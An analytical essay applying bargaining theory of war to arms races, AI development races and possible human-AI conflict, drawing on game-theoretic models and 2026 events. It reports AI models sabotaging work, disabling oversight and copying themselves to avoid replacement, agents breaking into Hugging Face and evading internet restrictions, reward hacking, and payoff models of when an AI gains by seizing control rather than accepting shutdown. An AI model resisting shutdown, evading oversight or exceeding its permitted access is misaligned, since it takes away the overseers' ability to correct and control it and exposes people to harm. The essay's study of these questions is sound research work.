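According to Slantchev, Mao took China into the Korean War in 1950 partly because American forces on the Yalu River would have put China on a permanent war footing, which he thought would be ruinously expensive for a country that had just come out of a civil war. The war kept American troops away from the Yalu, but they stayed in South Korea after the armistice, so China still had to guard against them.

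### Whether victory ends the spending

Powell's result depends on the winner being able to stop arming. A winner with other enemies would have to keep much of its army. The defeated state may also survive, as it usually has. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 (64 percent) ended without total military victory.

Suppose that both sides return to their prewar arms spending after 64 percent of wars, and that neither needs to arm after the rest. The table shows what peace and war are each worth to the two sides combined.

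| Arms spending per side, per period | Peace | War, if it always ends the need to arm | War, if spending resumes 64 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 0.10 | 8 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 8 | 6.1 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 4.2 |

Under the second assumption, each side would have to spend about 0.28 per period, more than half its income, before war became the better choice. The historical rate is only a rough guide, because a settlement can reduce the need for arms even if both states survive.

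Even total victory may bring only temporary relief. Slantchev cites research showing that defeated countries tend to recover within a generation. If each side spent 0.15 before the war and the rivalry later resumed in full, war would be worthwhile only if the respite lasted at least eleven periods.

### The cost of containing Iraq

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls the general problem "costly peace" and tries to show that it has caused real wars. Arming is only one way peace can be costly. Outsiders may punish two parties for remaining at peace. The sanctions on Iraq after the Gulf War, for example, gave Iraqis a reason to rebel against Saddam Hussein. One side may also take so much from the other that the victim produces less, which is how Coe explains the American War of Independence.

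Coe's example of a war caused by the cost of arming is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies contained Iraq with economic sanctions, no-fly zones, nearby troops, weapons inspections and occasional air strikes. In his model, as long as the United States keeps up these measures, Iraq is unlikely to acquire nuclear weapons, which removes the usual motive for preventive war. Under assumptions he defends from the historical record, the United States goes to war if containment costs the two sides more than war would, and otherwise continues containment.

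Coe argues that the cost of containing Iraq rose during the 1990s while the expected cost of war fell. The sanctions became unpopular abroad because they impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and American companies had to obey them while Russian, French and Chinese competitors did not. The growth of al-Qaeda increased the danger to American troops in the region. Some of these costs, such as the loss of goodwill, are hard to measure, so someone who weighed them differently could conclude that containment was still less costly than war.

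Coe's explanation can hold even though Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes in the hope of getting the sanctions lifted, and Coe thinks it would have resumed its nuclear work if containment had lapsed. Even if American leaders had known that the nuclear programme was dormant, they would still have had to pay for containment to keep it that way.

This explanation combines a commitment problem with poor monitoring and a bad forecast. If the United States could have seen any new nuclear effort at once and responded immediately, the threat of a response would have deterred Iraq, and in Coe's model containment would have been unnecessary. American leaders also had to compare containment with the war they expected, and the actual war was far more expensive. If they had known its true cost, containment might have been the better choice under Coe's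 own condition.

Coe concludes that outside attempts to prevent wars of this kind can leave both sides worse off. Suppose that each side must spend 0.15 on arms and that outsiders threaten penalties that would reduce the value of war from 4 to 3 for each side. The sides then stay at peace and get 3.5 each, less than the 4 they could have expected from fighting without the penalties. The penalties prevent the war but don't reduce the arms spending that made it attractive. This calculation includes only what the two governments value. Giving full weight to the people who would die, or to neighbouring countries, could easily make peace the better outcome.

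### An armed peace that lasts

Rivals arm far more often than they fight. When arming costs 0.05 per side, the two sides together spend 1 of their 10 units, half of what a war would destroy, so they stay at peace and keep arming. Both would prefer a deal to avoid this spending, but it fails because nobody can enforce it. Spending on AI driven by rivalry could be wasteful in the same way.

When two sides cannot trust each other's promises, they may fight, but they may also find a cheaper alternative. Coe points out that bargaining models that omit such alternatives will predict too many wars. Slantchev gives an example in which a declining side's chance of winning will fall from 75 to 25 percent over ten years. It can expect $14 billion from attacking now. If it buys a defence that keeps its chance from falling below 50 percent, waiting is worth up to $16 billion minus the price of the defence.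 It therefore buys the defence if it costs less than $2 billion and attacks if it costs more.

Deterrence also requires a believable threat, and buying more weapons may not provide one. Leventoğlu and Slantchev show this by modeling war as a series of battles that either side can start with a surprise attack. Suppose, for example, that the attacker would gain 0.5 from surprise and lose 0.2 in each battle. If the victim were sure to fight three battles, the attacker would lose 0.6 and be deterred. But if the victim would rather settle after the first battle, the attacker expects to lose only 0.2 and goes ahead. Neither side can credibly threaten a long war because both want peace.

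In this model, a large, rapid shift in power is not enough to cause war if each side can credibly threaten to fight for long enough. Fighting can eventually make such threats credible because it destroys much of what a longer war could win. By then, both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the prize at the start. Powell's comparison shows how expensive deterrence can become before war is preferable, while this model explains why deterrence may fail even when both sides are well armed.

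*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) adds another reason to arm. In its model, states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and their weapons both deter war and influence how they settle other disputes. A state may therefore buy more weapons than it needs for its own safety to get better terms in those disputes.

A small example shows why knowing about this waste does not end it. Suppose the sides split 0.8 of each period's unit equally and divide the other 0.2 in proportion to their spending on arms. If each spends 0.05, neither can gain by changing its spending alone. Each gets half the unit and keeps 0.45 after arms spending. If both cut their spending to 0.01, each would still get half and would keep 0.49. But if only one side cut to 0.01, the other could spend about 0.035, take more than three-quarters of the disputed 0.2, and keep about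 0.52. Both sides can foresee this, so each has a good reason not to cut first.

Repeated dealings can change the result. Suppose both sides cut to 0.01 and understand that if either exceeds the limit, both will go back to 0.05 for good. A side that cheats gains about 0.03 once, then loses 0.04 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later losses are worth 0.36 today. The limit holds as long as the discount factor is above about 0.43. No court has to enforce it, because each side would choose to go back to 0.05 if it expected the other to do so.

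The threat of going back works only if the other side notices the cheating reasonably soon. In the example, a side that could hide its extra spending for eight periods would gain slightly more than it later lost. The limit would also fail if the sides expected their dealings to end at a known date. Neither could be punished for cheating in the last period, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the start.

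A side that can win a war before its rival rearms has less to fear from later punishment. At 0.01 each, peace is worth 4.9 to each side and winning a war is worth 8. If a secret build-up would raise its chance of winning above about 61 percent, a side would do better to break the limit and attack. Deep cuts in arsenals can make that advantage easier to gain, since ten hidden missiles matter much more when each side has ten than when each has a thousand. Two governments that want to spend less may therefore keep larger arsenals than they would need if each were sure it would see the other rearm.

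## The AI race among developers and states that know the risks

Rivals in an AI race can waste money, as rivals in an arms race do, but they can also endanger everyone by building AI faster than they can make it safe. A company or government that understands this danger may still hurry if it expects its rivals to. Such a race is a commitment problem if all the rivals would prefer to slow down together, but at least one would gain by breaking an agreement to do so.

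### When hurrying is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that have the same information and choose their pace at the same time. Each can develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive benefits worth *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes an expected loss of *c* on both from misuse, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers.

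The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains in the race by accelerating while its rival does not. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent, which is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The table shows what a country can expect when *c* is below 1.6 and when it is above.

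| Shared loss *c* | Both go slowly | It alone accelerates | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 4 |

When *c* is 1, each country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. So both accelerate and get 5 each, although they could have had 6 each. They already know everything about the game, so more information would not help.

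When *c* is 2, a country no longer gains by accelerating if its rival goes slowly. It still gains by accelerating if its rival accelerates, because it will bear the loss of 2 either way. Both going slowly and both accelerating are therefore equilibria, which makes this a coordination game. Neither country would gain by breaking an agreement to go slowly, but each needs to be confident that the other will keep it. A country should go slowly if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above 1.6 ÷ *c*. That threshold is 80 percent when *c* is 2 and 40 percent when *c* is 4, so the countries need less trust when the danger is greater.

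Abraham and colleagues do not estimate these quantities, so their model cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. In the model, a better outcome for the country that comes second weakens the incentive to accelerate. If that country could expect 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 1.6 to 0.8, and a shared loss of 1 would be enough to discourage it. The model also assumes that a second country's acceleration adds no further danger. If it added a loss of more than 1.6 in the original example, a country would do better to go slowly even if its rival accelerated.

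In a second version of the model, development continues in rounds until AGI arrives, so the countries can agree to go slowly and threaten to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival can respond. If *c* is 1 and earnings before AGI are ignored, the agreement holds as long as the chance of this happening is below 62.5 percent. Those earnings help the agreement if careful development is more profitable, and hurt it if a country that rushes ahead wins the customers.

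In the study, the chance that AGI will arrive in the next round stays constant. If that chance instead rises as the technology improves, an agreement that was safe for years could fail shortly before AGI arrives. Faster detection of cheating would make such a failure less likely.

### Why a larger catastrophe might not slow the race

In the RAND model, a large enough danger removes the temptation to accelerate alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about a race that is already under way. In its model, one side deploys AGI first and the other becomes the follower. The AGI is safe with probability *π* and is then worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side *D*. Deployment also costs the leader *I*, so the two sides can expect

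leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, so it doesn't affect a side's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. But the leader still expects a net loss if (1 − *S*)*πV* is less than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. The paper calls the conditions where both inequalities hold the "suicide region".

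Suppose *V* is 100, *π* is 0.6, *D* is 200, *I* is 1 and the follower gets no share. Leading is worth −21 and following −80, while each side would get 0 if nobody deployed. Doubling *D* to 400 lowers the values of leading and following to −101 and −160. Leading is still better by 59, though both sides would have good reason to wait together. If more safety research raised *π* to 0.9 with *D* at its original 200, leading would be worth 69 and the follower's expected loss would shrink to 20.

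The paper assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but in the example leading is better than following as long as the follower's share is below about 49 percent. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this comparison only if it hurts both sides equally. The result depends most on the assumption that each side expects its rival to deploy if it waits. If a side were sure that its rival would wait too, it would get −21 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it would wait.

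If a side instead thinks its rival will deploy with probability *r*, waiting is worth −80*r*, which is better than −21 if *r* is below about 26 percent. If *D* is 400, that threshold rises to about 63 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore encourages restraint unless the rival is almost certain to deploy. In the suicide region, racing comes from mistrust, as in RAND's coordination game, because neither side would want to deploy if it were sure the other would wait.

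A side that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of building safe AGI at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5, letting the rival go first adds 0.1 × 200 = 20 to its expected loss. A larger *D* then makes racing more attractive. According to the paper, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have all justified their companies' part in the race on these grounds. At most one developer can be the most careful, so if several believe they are, some of the pressure to race comes from mistaken beliefs.

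The paper suggests making the first side to deploy liable for unsafe deployment, or making it share the prize with the follower. In the example, the follower would have to get almost 50 percent of the prize to stop a side from deploying before the expected benefits to both sides together outweighed the risk. Someone would also have to make the winner hand over that share.

### What rivals learn by watching each other

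Rivals who could see each other's progress might learn that they had no need to hurry, or that the race was closer than they had thought. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to show, in a simple model, how such information affects safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing to a successful rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

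If two teams have an enmity of 0.9 and each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level equal to its capability divided by 1.9. If each knows both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.4 and its rival's is 1.3. When capabilities are secret, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.74, so the risk of disaster is 26 percent. When they are public, the leader sees that its lead is 0.1 and cuts safety to 0.11, which raises the risk to 89 percent. If the rival's capability is instead 0.3, the leader takes full precautions once it knows this, and the risk falls from 26 percent to zero.

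Whether openness is safer on average depends on how often the teams are close in capability and how much they mind losing (their enmity). With an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is 42 percent when capabilities are public and 33 percent when they are private. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 42 percent with public capabilities and 56 percent with private ones. In both cases, two teams that did not know even their own capabilities would take full precautions.

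In that model the team with the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead in performance, which is again capability minus safety, and on how decisive the race is. If *m* measures decisiveness and *k* is each state's performance, state 1 wins with probability

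*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>*mk*<sub>1</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*mk*<sub>2</sub></sup>).

A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above 6.

As *m* falls, luck matters more and cutting safety does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Two states that know they are close in capability therefore become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, and a weak one may keep cutting safety in case its rival is weak too. At lower levels of *m*, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

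In a close and highly decisive race, cutting corners is a commitment problem. Two equally capable states with an enmity of 0.9 would each get a payoff of 0.55 if both took full precautions. But when the better performer is sure to win, each can gain by cutting safety slightly, and they end up with almost no safety and a payoff near zero, even though both can foresee this. In a lopsided race, the same information removes the reason to cut corners, so the claim that shared knowledge cannot help is too broad.

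Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so better information would have weakened the case for rushing. Accurate information had the opposite effect after the launch of Sputnik, which showed Americans that they were slightly behind in space and led them to speed up. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model because the researchers chose them as illustrations.

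A large gap between the leader and a lagging state may not be safe if the two are hostile enough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier study by Stafford and others in which a larger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. A state that would hate to lose may gamble on an unsafe system because it has little chance of winning with a safe one.

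Leading AI companies publish their benchmark results, so they know that their capabilities are close. They have also overtaken one another every few weeks, which suggests that small leads have not yet been decisive. If developers came to believe that the next lead would be permanent, for instance because the winner's AI could rapidly improve itself, publishing these results would become more dangerous.

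### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits both RAND games, since going slowly alone is the worst outcome in each. The new policy also resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where the leader is more careful when it is further ahead.

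The change shows why Anthropic's competitors might not rely on a voluntary promise, since Anthropic was free to rewrite this one. It does not show that Anthropic would break an agreement that its competitors were keeping. Outsiders also cannot be sure why Anthropic dropped the pledge, because a company that only wanted to keep selling better models would have had the same reason to drop it.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief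 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

The letter is what one would expect from people who want to be able to slow down together but cannot arrange it among themselves. But signing it required little sacrifice and committed nobody to slow down immediately. In its statement of support, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI says that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company that considered today's risks acceptable and wanted to stay ahead in the meantime could say the same.

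Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Yet some of them slowed down alone that summer, which a developer in a strict prisoner's dilemma would never do. Altman said that the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that for two weeks it had paused training aimed at deployment, and that it had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

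One explanation is that a developer gives up little by pausing briefly. If a pause lowered its chance of being first from 50 to 49 percent in the RAND example, the developer would lose only 0.08, so even a small reduction in danger would justify the pause. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that any company would slow down alone for a year.

The harm also fell partly on the companies responsible. A developer whose agents break into other firms can lose customers and face lawsuits or investigations, whether or not its rivals slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a limited disaster will not slow the race unless it changes the players' payoffs. OpenAI did slow down after one, but private losses of this kind change a developer's payoffs, as would the liability that the paper recommends.

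It is harder to argue that OpenAI gave up little with its next pause. In September it said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it first had to be confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October. OpenAI was willing to accept a delay of unknown length when it doubted its control over its own systems, but this was not an agreement to slow down because AI in general was advancing too fast.

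### Distrust, disagreement and the wish to win

Amodei proposed a broader slowdown on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Altman agreed with the general aim and promised to match that step, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

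Anthropic thus acted alone on the measure that would probably slow it down the least, and left the pace of development to a joint decision. A developer would behave this way if it were willing to slow down but feared doing so alone. In their replies, its rivals publicly shared this worry, or wanted to appear to, but the replies do not show how much progress any of them would give up.

Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Disagreement about whether a slowdown is needed can keep every developer racing. If most developers put the shared loss in the RAND example at 2 and one puts it at 1, that developer will accelerate even if it is sure the others will hold back. The others will then accelerate too, because they will bear the loss anyway.

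Better evidence about the danger might end a race of this kind. If it showed that the loss was 2, the holdout would no longer expect to gain by accelerating alone. But if it showed that the loss was 1, the others would learn that they too would gain by breaking an agreement, and a commitment problem would replace the disagreement.

More developers make both problems worse. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take full precautions. Five such teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, however, more teams can make the race safer, because a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win.

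Some developers also want to stay ahead for reasons other than distrust. A few days before the letter, Amodei had warned about authoritarian governments building AI models more powerful than American ones, and called for a crackdown on large-scale copying of models, as Willison recounts. Someone who wants to keep such governments behind would reject a slowdown that let China catch up. That danger may be smaller than it looks. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs would fall much further behind if they could not follow American ones, so if American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might too.

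Two developers that both want to win can still gain from agreeing to slow down. Suppose the leader in the RAND example has an 80 percent chance of being first, whether both sides hurry or both go slowly, and the shared loss from racing is 1. Racing is worth 7.4 to the leader and 2.6 to its rival, while slowing down together is worth 8.4 and 3.6. The leader would refuse any terms that cut its chance of being first below 67.5 percent, however much it trusted its rival to keep them. If a leading developer rejected a slowdown that it could verify and that preserved its lead, it would more likely be because it thought the danger was small than because it distrusted its rival.

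## Conflict between humans and AI systems

Developers racing to build advanced AI share the risk of losing control of it. This could happen through an accident or through a conflict in which each side understands what the other wants. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies Fearon and Powell's bargaining theory to such a conflict between humanity and AI systems. Earlier writers on AI risk had mostly feared that an AI would carry out its assigned objective in a harmful, unforeseen way. Totschnig's *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that they had neglected the possibility that an AI would see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately attack them.

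### What would make an AI system a party

Goldstein, a philosopher, considers AGI whose goals conflict with people's, which can predict what others will do and plan around it, and whose abilities are roughly human. The last condition matters because a much weaker system could do little harm, and a much stronger one would have little or no reason to bargain with people.

The argument does not require an AI to be conscious. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing goals in directly, and a system may learn to pursue something else that earned the same rewards. In one boat-racing game, an AI learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, instead of finishing the race. More resources would help a system reach almost any goal, and it can't pursue its goal if someone switches it off.

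AI systems would also have to act together on a large scale. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes, then pooling money and setting up forces to protect each other. He adds that they would not need a government, since loosely organised groups can fight a civil war. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face suggests that coordination may not be the hardest part.

### Which causes would survive complete information

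Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war. Benchmark scores do not translate into a chance of victory, the two sides have never fought a war, and even an AI's developers cannot fully explain how it reaches its decisions. Some people may assume that AI will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%. As with states, this disagreement can mean that no division satisfies both sides, but complete information would remove this cause of war.

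The second cause of conflict is a shift in power. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers add data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps, and faster if the systems improve themselves. In the running example, a 0.9 chance of winning makes war today worth 7.2 to humans. If the AI will make all the bargaining offers later, humans attack when they expect their chance of winning to fall below about 0.86. If they expect it to fall below about 0.61, they attack regardless of how the two sides bargain. Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities, which would reduce disagreement about the odds but could also show humans that their chance of winning would soon fall.

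Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are a right for AI systems to improve themselves and an off switch that they agree to leave in place. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right allows a limited shift. Fearon's work on territory suggests that this is too pessimistic, because rivals can sometimes concede power in small steps. Humans could, for example, expand an AI's computing power gradually. An off switch is harder to divide because it either works or does not.

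The third cause, missing focal points, affects how far a war would go once it began. Human enemies can limit a war by respecting obvious lines, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so neither side would know which limits the other expected it to keep. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3 and leaves the enemy with 0. Each side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

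This problem could also persist under complete information, because even if the sides knew all the payoffs, they would not know which outcome to expect. Goldstein calls it a commitment problem, but it differs from the one caused by a shift in power because neither side would gain by breaking a limit that it expected the other to keep. The sides therefore need a way to agree on the limits more than they need someone to enforce them.

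### Shutting down first or resisting first

Goldstein says little about first strikes, except that a rising side might foresee a preventive attack and strike first. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein examine the motives on both sides more closely, starting from the fact that an AI system is its developer's property. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company has good reason to delete or retrain the current system. The company gets the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone who might take the company's side.

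The AI also has a reason to resist, since deletion or retraining would keep it from achieving its current goal. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. In one of the studies, the models had picked up their objectives from the test itself, so that study is better evidence that a system with a goal may resist replacement than it is that current systems have lasting goals of their own.

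Half-measures would be dangerous for either side. An AI that killed one executive to prevent a shutdown would face retaliation from many other people, and humans who disabled an AI only temporarily could expect it to fight back later. Salib and Goldstein therefore treat an attack as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

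The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other versions of the game are possible. If war were so destructive that attacking alone brought only 2,500, a side that expected peace would have no reason to attack.

### A formal model of confrontation

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, derives the AI's motive from its chance of being shut down. The AI gets 1 unit in every period in which it runs. If it cooperates, humans shut it down permanently with probability *s* in each period. It can instead seize control, which means giving up the current unit and paying a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. With a discount factor of *δ*, the two choices are worth

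cooperating: 1 ÷ [1 − *δ*(1 − *s*)]

seizing control: *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) − *C*.

The AI's incentive to confront humans is the value of seizing control minus the value of cooperating. If *δ* is 0.9 and *s* is 10 percent, cooperating is worth 5.26 and seizing control is worth 9 − *C*, so the AI gains by seizing control if *C* is below about 3.74. A more patient AI, with *δ* at 0.99, would gain by seizing control if *C* were below about 48.75, even with a shutdown risk of only 1 percent per period. With *δ* at 0.5, the AI would not seize control even if *C* were zero and the shutdown risk were 50 percent.

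Saklakov then lets humans respond by either trusting the AI or shutting it down first, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight.

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust the AI | High for both | Very low for humans; the value of seizing control for the AI |
| Humans shut it down first | Moderate for humans; zero for the AI | Low for both |

Peace is an equilibrium if the AI's incentive is negative, because the AI then prefers to cooperate when humans trust it, and humans prefer to trust an AI that cooperates. If the incentive is zero or positive, humans cannot count on the AI to cooperate, so they try to shut it down and it fights. Saklakov assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, so the conflict does not depend on a misunderstanding.

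A negative incentive allows peace but does not guarantee it. Suppose *C* is 5, so that seizing control is worth 4 to the AI and cooperating is worth 5.26. Suppose also that resisting a shutdown is worth 1 and submitting is worth 0. The AI will fight if it is sure that humans are about to shut it down, and humans will shut it down if they are sure that it will fight. The AI will cooperate only if it thinks the probability that humans will trust it is above about 44 percent.

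Human precautions against an AI system seizing control can also give it an incentive to do so. With *C* at 5, seizing control becomes the system's better choice if the risk of shutdown rises from 10 percent to more than about 17 percent per period. Saklakov notes that fear of an imminent shutdown could have this effect but keeps the incentive fixed when analysing the game.

In the model, attempts to seize control also always succeed. At *C* = 3, seizing control is worth 6, or 0.74 more than cooperating. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, it would try only if its chance of success were above about 92 percent. Saklakov's conclusion that a far-sighted AI without an aversion to harming people will fight by default therefore applies mainly to systems that are almost sure to win. His other main result is that an AI with a large enough built-in penalty for seizing control will never do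 so. This follows directly from how the model is set up and does not show how to build such an AI.

The model also leaves out bargaining. At *C* = 3, humans could make cooperation the better choice for the AI by giving it slightly more than 0.14 extra per period, or by cutting the risk of shutdown below about 7 percent. Both would be promises, and the AI would have to believe that humans would keep them after it had given up its chance to seize control.

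### Giving both sides something to lose

Threatening an AI with punishment would not help much if it already expected deletion. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would prevent conflict on its own. In their example, such a right might give an AI that works under human control 1,500 instead of 0, and leave humans with 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI would then prefer obeying to going to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans would still get more than the 3,000 they would have if they left it alone. But if humans got only 3,999 from attacking or exploiting a peaceful AI before granting the right, they could not give it more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. The right also only transfers value from humans to the AI, so humans would gain by revoking it.

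They propose instead that the law let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain harms, as corporations can. People could then offer computing power in return for, say, a cure for a cancer, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the deal. Fines could also deter an AI that owned property. However, courts could not enforce a pact never to attack, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack, so peace would have to depend on the value of future trade.

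Suppose trade adds *g* per period to each side's 3,000 as long as neither attacks. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting trade is worth 10*g*, so peace is better than attacking a peaceful partner once *g* is above 200. A side that expects to be attacked would still do better to attack, since trade would end anyway. Trade therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. At *g* = 300, holding back is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. At *g* = 1,000, that threshold falls to about 11 percent.

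Humans would write these laws and run the courts, so they could later repeal the rights. Salib and Goldstein reply that changing the law is slow and that both sides would lose from ending profitable trade. But trade gives people a reason to keep some capable AI, not necessarily the one they have. If a company could train a replacement that did the same work without demanding payment, people might keep most of the gains after deleting the original. An AI that expected this would have less reason to rely on its rights.

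### If the AI outgrows the bargain

The AI may also stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could remain worthwhile even if AI became better than people at everything. If an AI can earn $100 an hour from research, it gains by paying a person less than $100 to do repairs that would take it an hour. But this only shows that hiring people is better for the AI than ignoring them. It might gain even more by taking the land and electricity they use, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a powerful enough system might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from attacking them.

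They also argue that gains from trade keep a declining side from attacking before its rival grows stronger. In the running example, whether this holds depends on who will get those gains. Suppose trade doubles the benefits of peace to 2 units per period, while war still leaves the winner only 8. Humans, who would win today with probability 0.9, never attack if they expect to keep all the later surplus. But if the AI will dictate terms later, they still attack when they expect their chance of winning to fall below about 0.72. If they expected it to fall to zero, they would hold back only if they also expected at least 48 percent of the later surplus. Property law could secure that share only if the AI still had reason to obey the law once it could win a war.

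### Whether there is anyone to bargain with

In all these models, humanity is one party and AI is another. One reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* doubted that either side would be so unified, and another objected that an AI disaster might be like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein replied that war requires only one AI, or a group acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Salib and Goldstein add that millions of copies of an AI with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker.

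Power and coordination are enough for a conflict, but a bargain also requires parties that last long enough to keep it. A developer may retrain an AI system, run many copies of it or replace it with a new version. A successor with different goals may have no reason to honour a contract that the original system signed, even if the original meant to honour it. If there were many copies, a court would have to decide which of them owned the system's property and which it could fine. Giving an AI a right to keep its goals might make its promises more reliable, but it would also prevent people from correcting goals that turned out to be dangerous.

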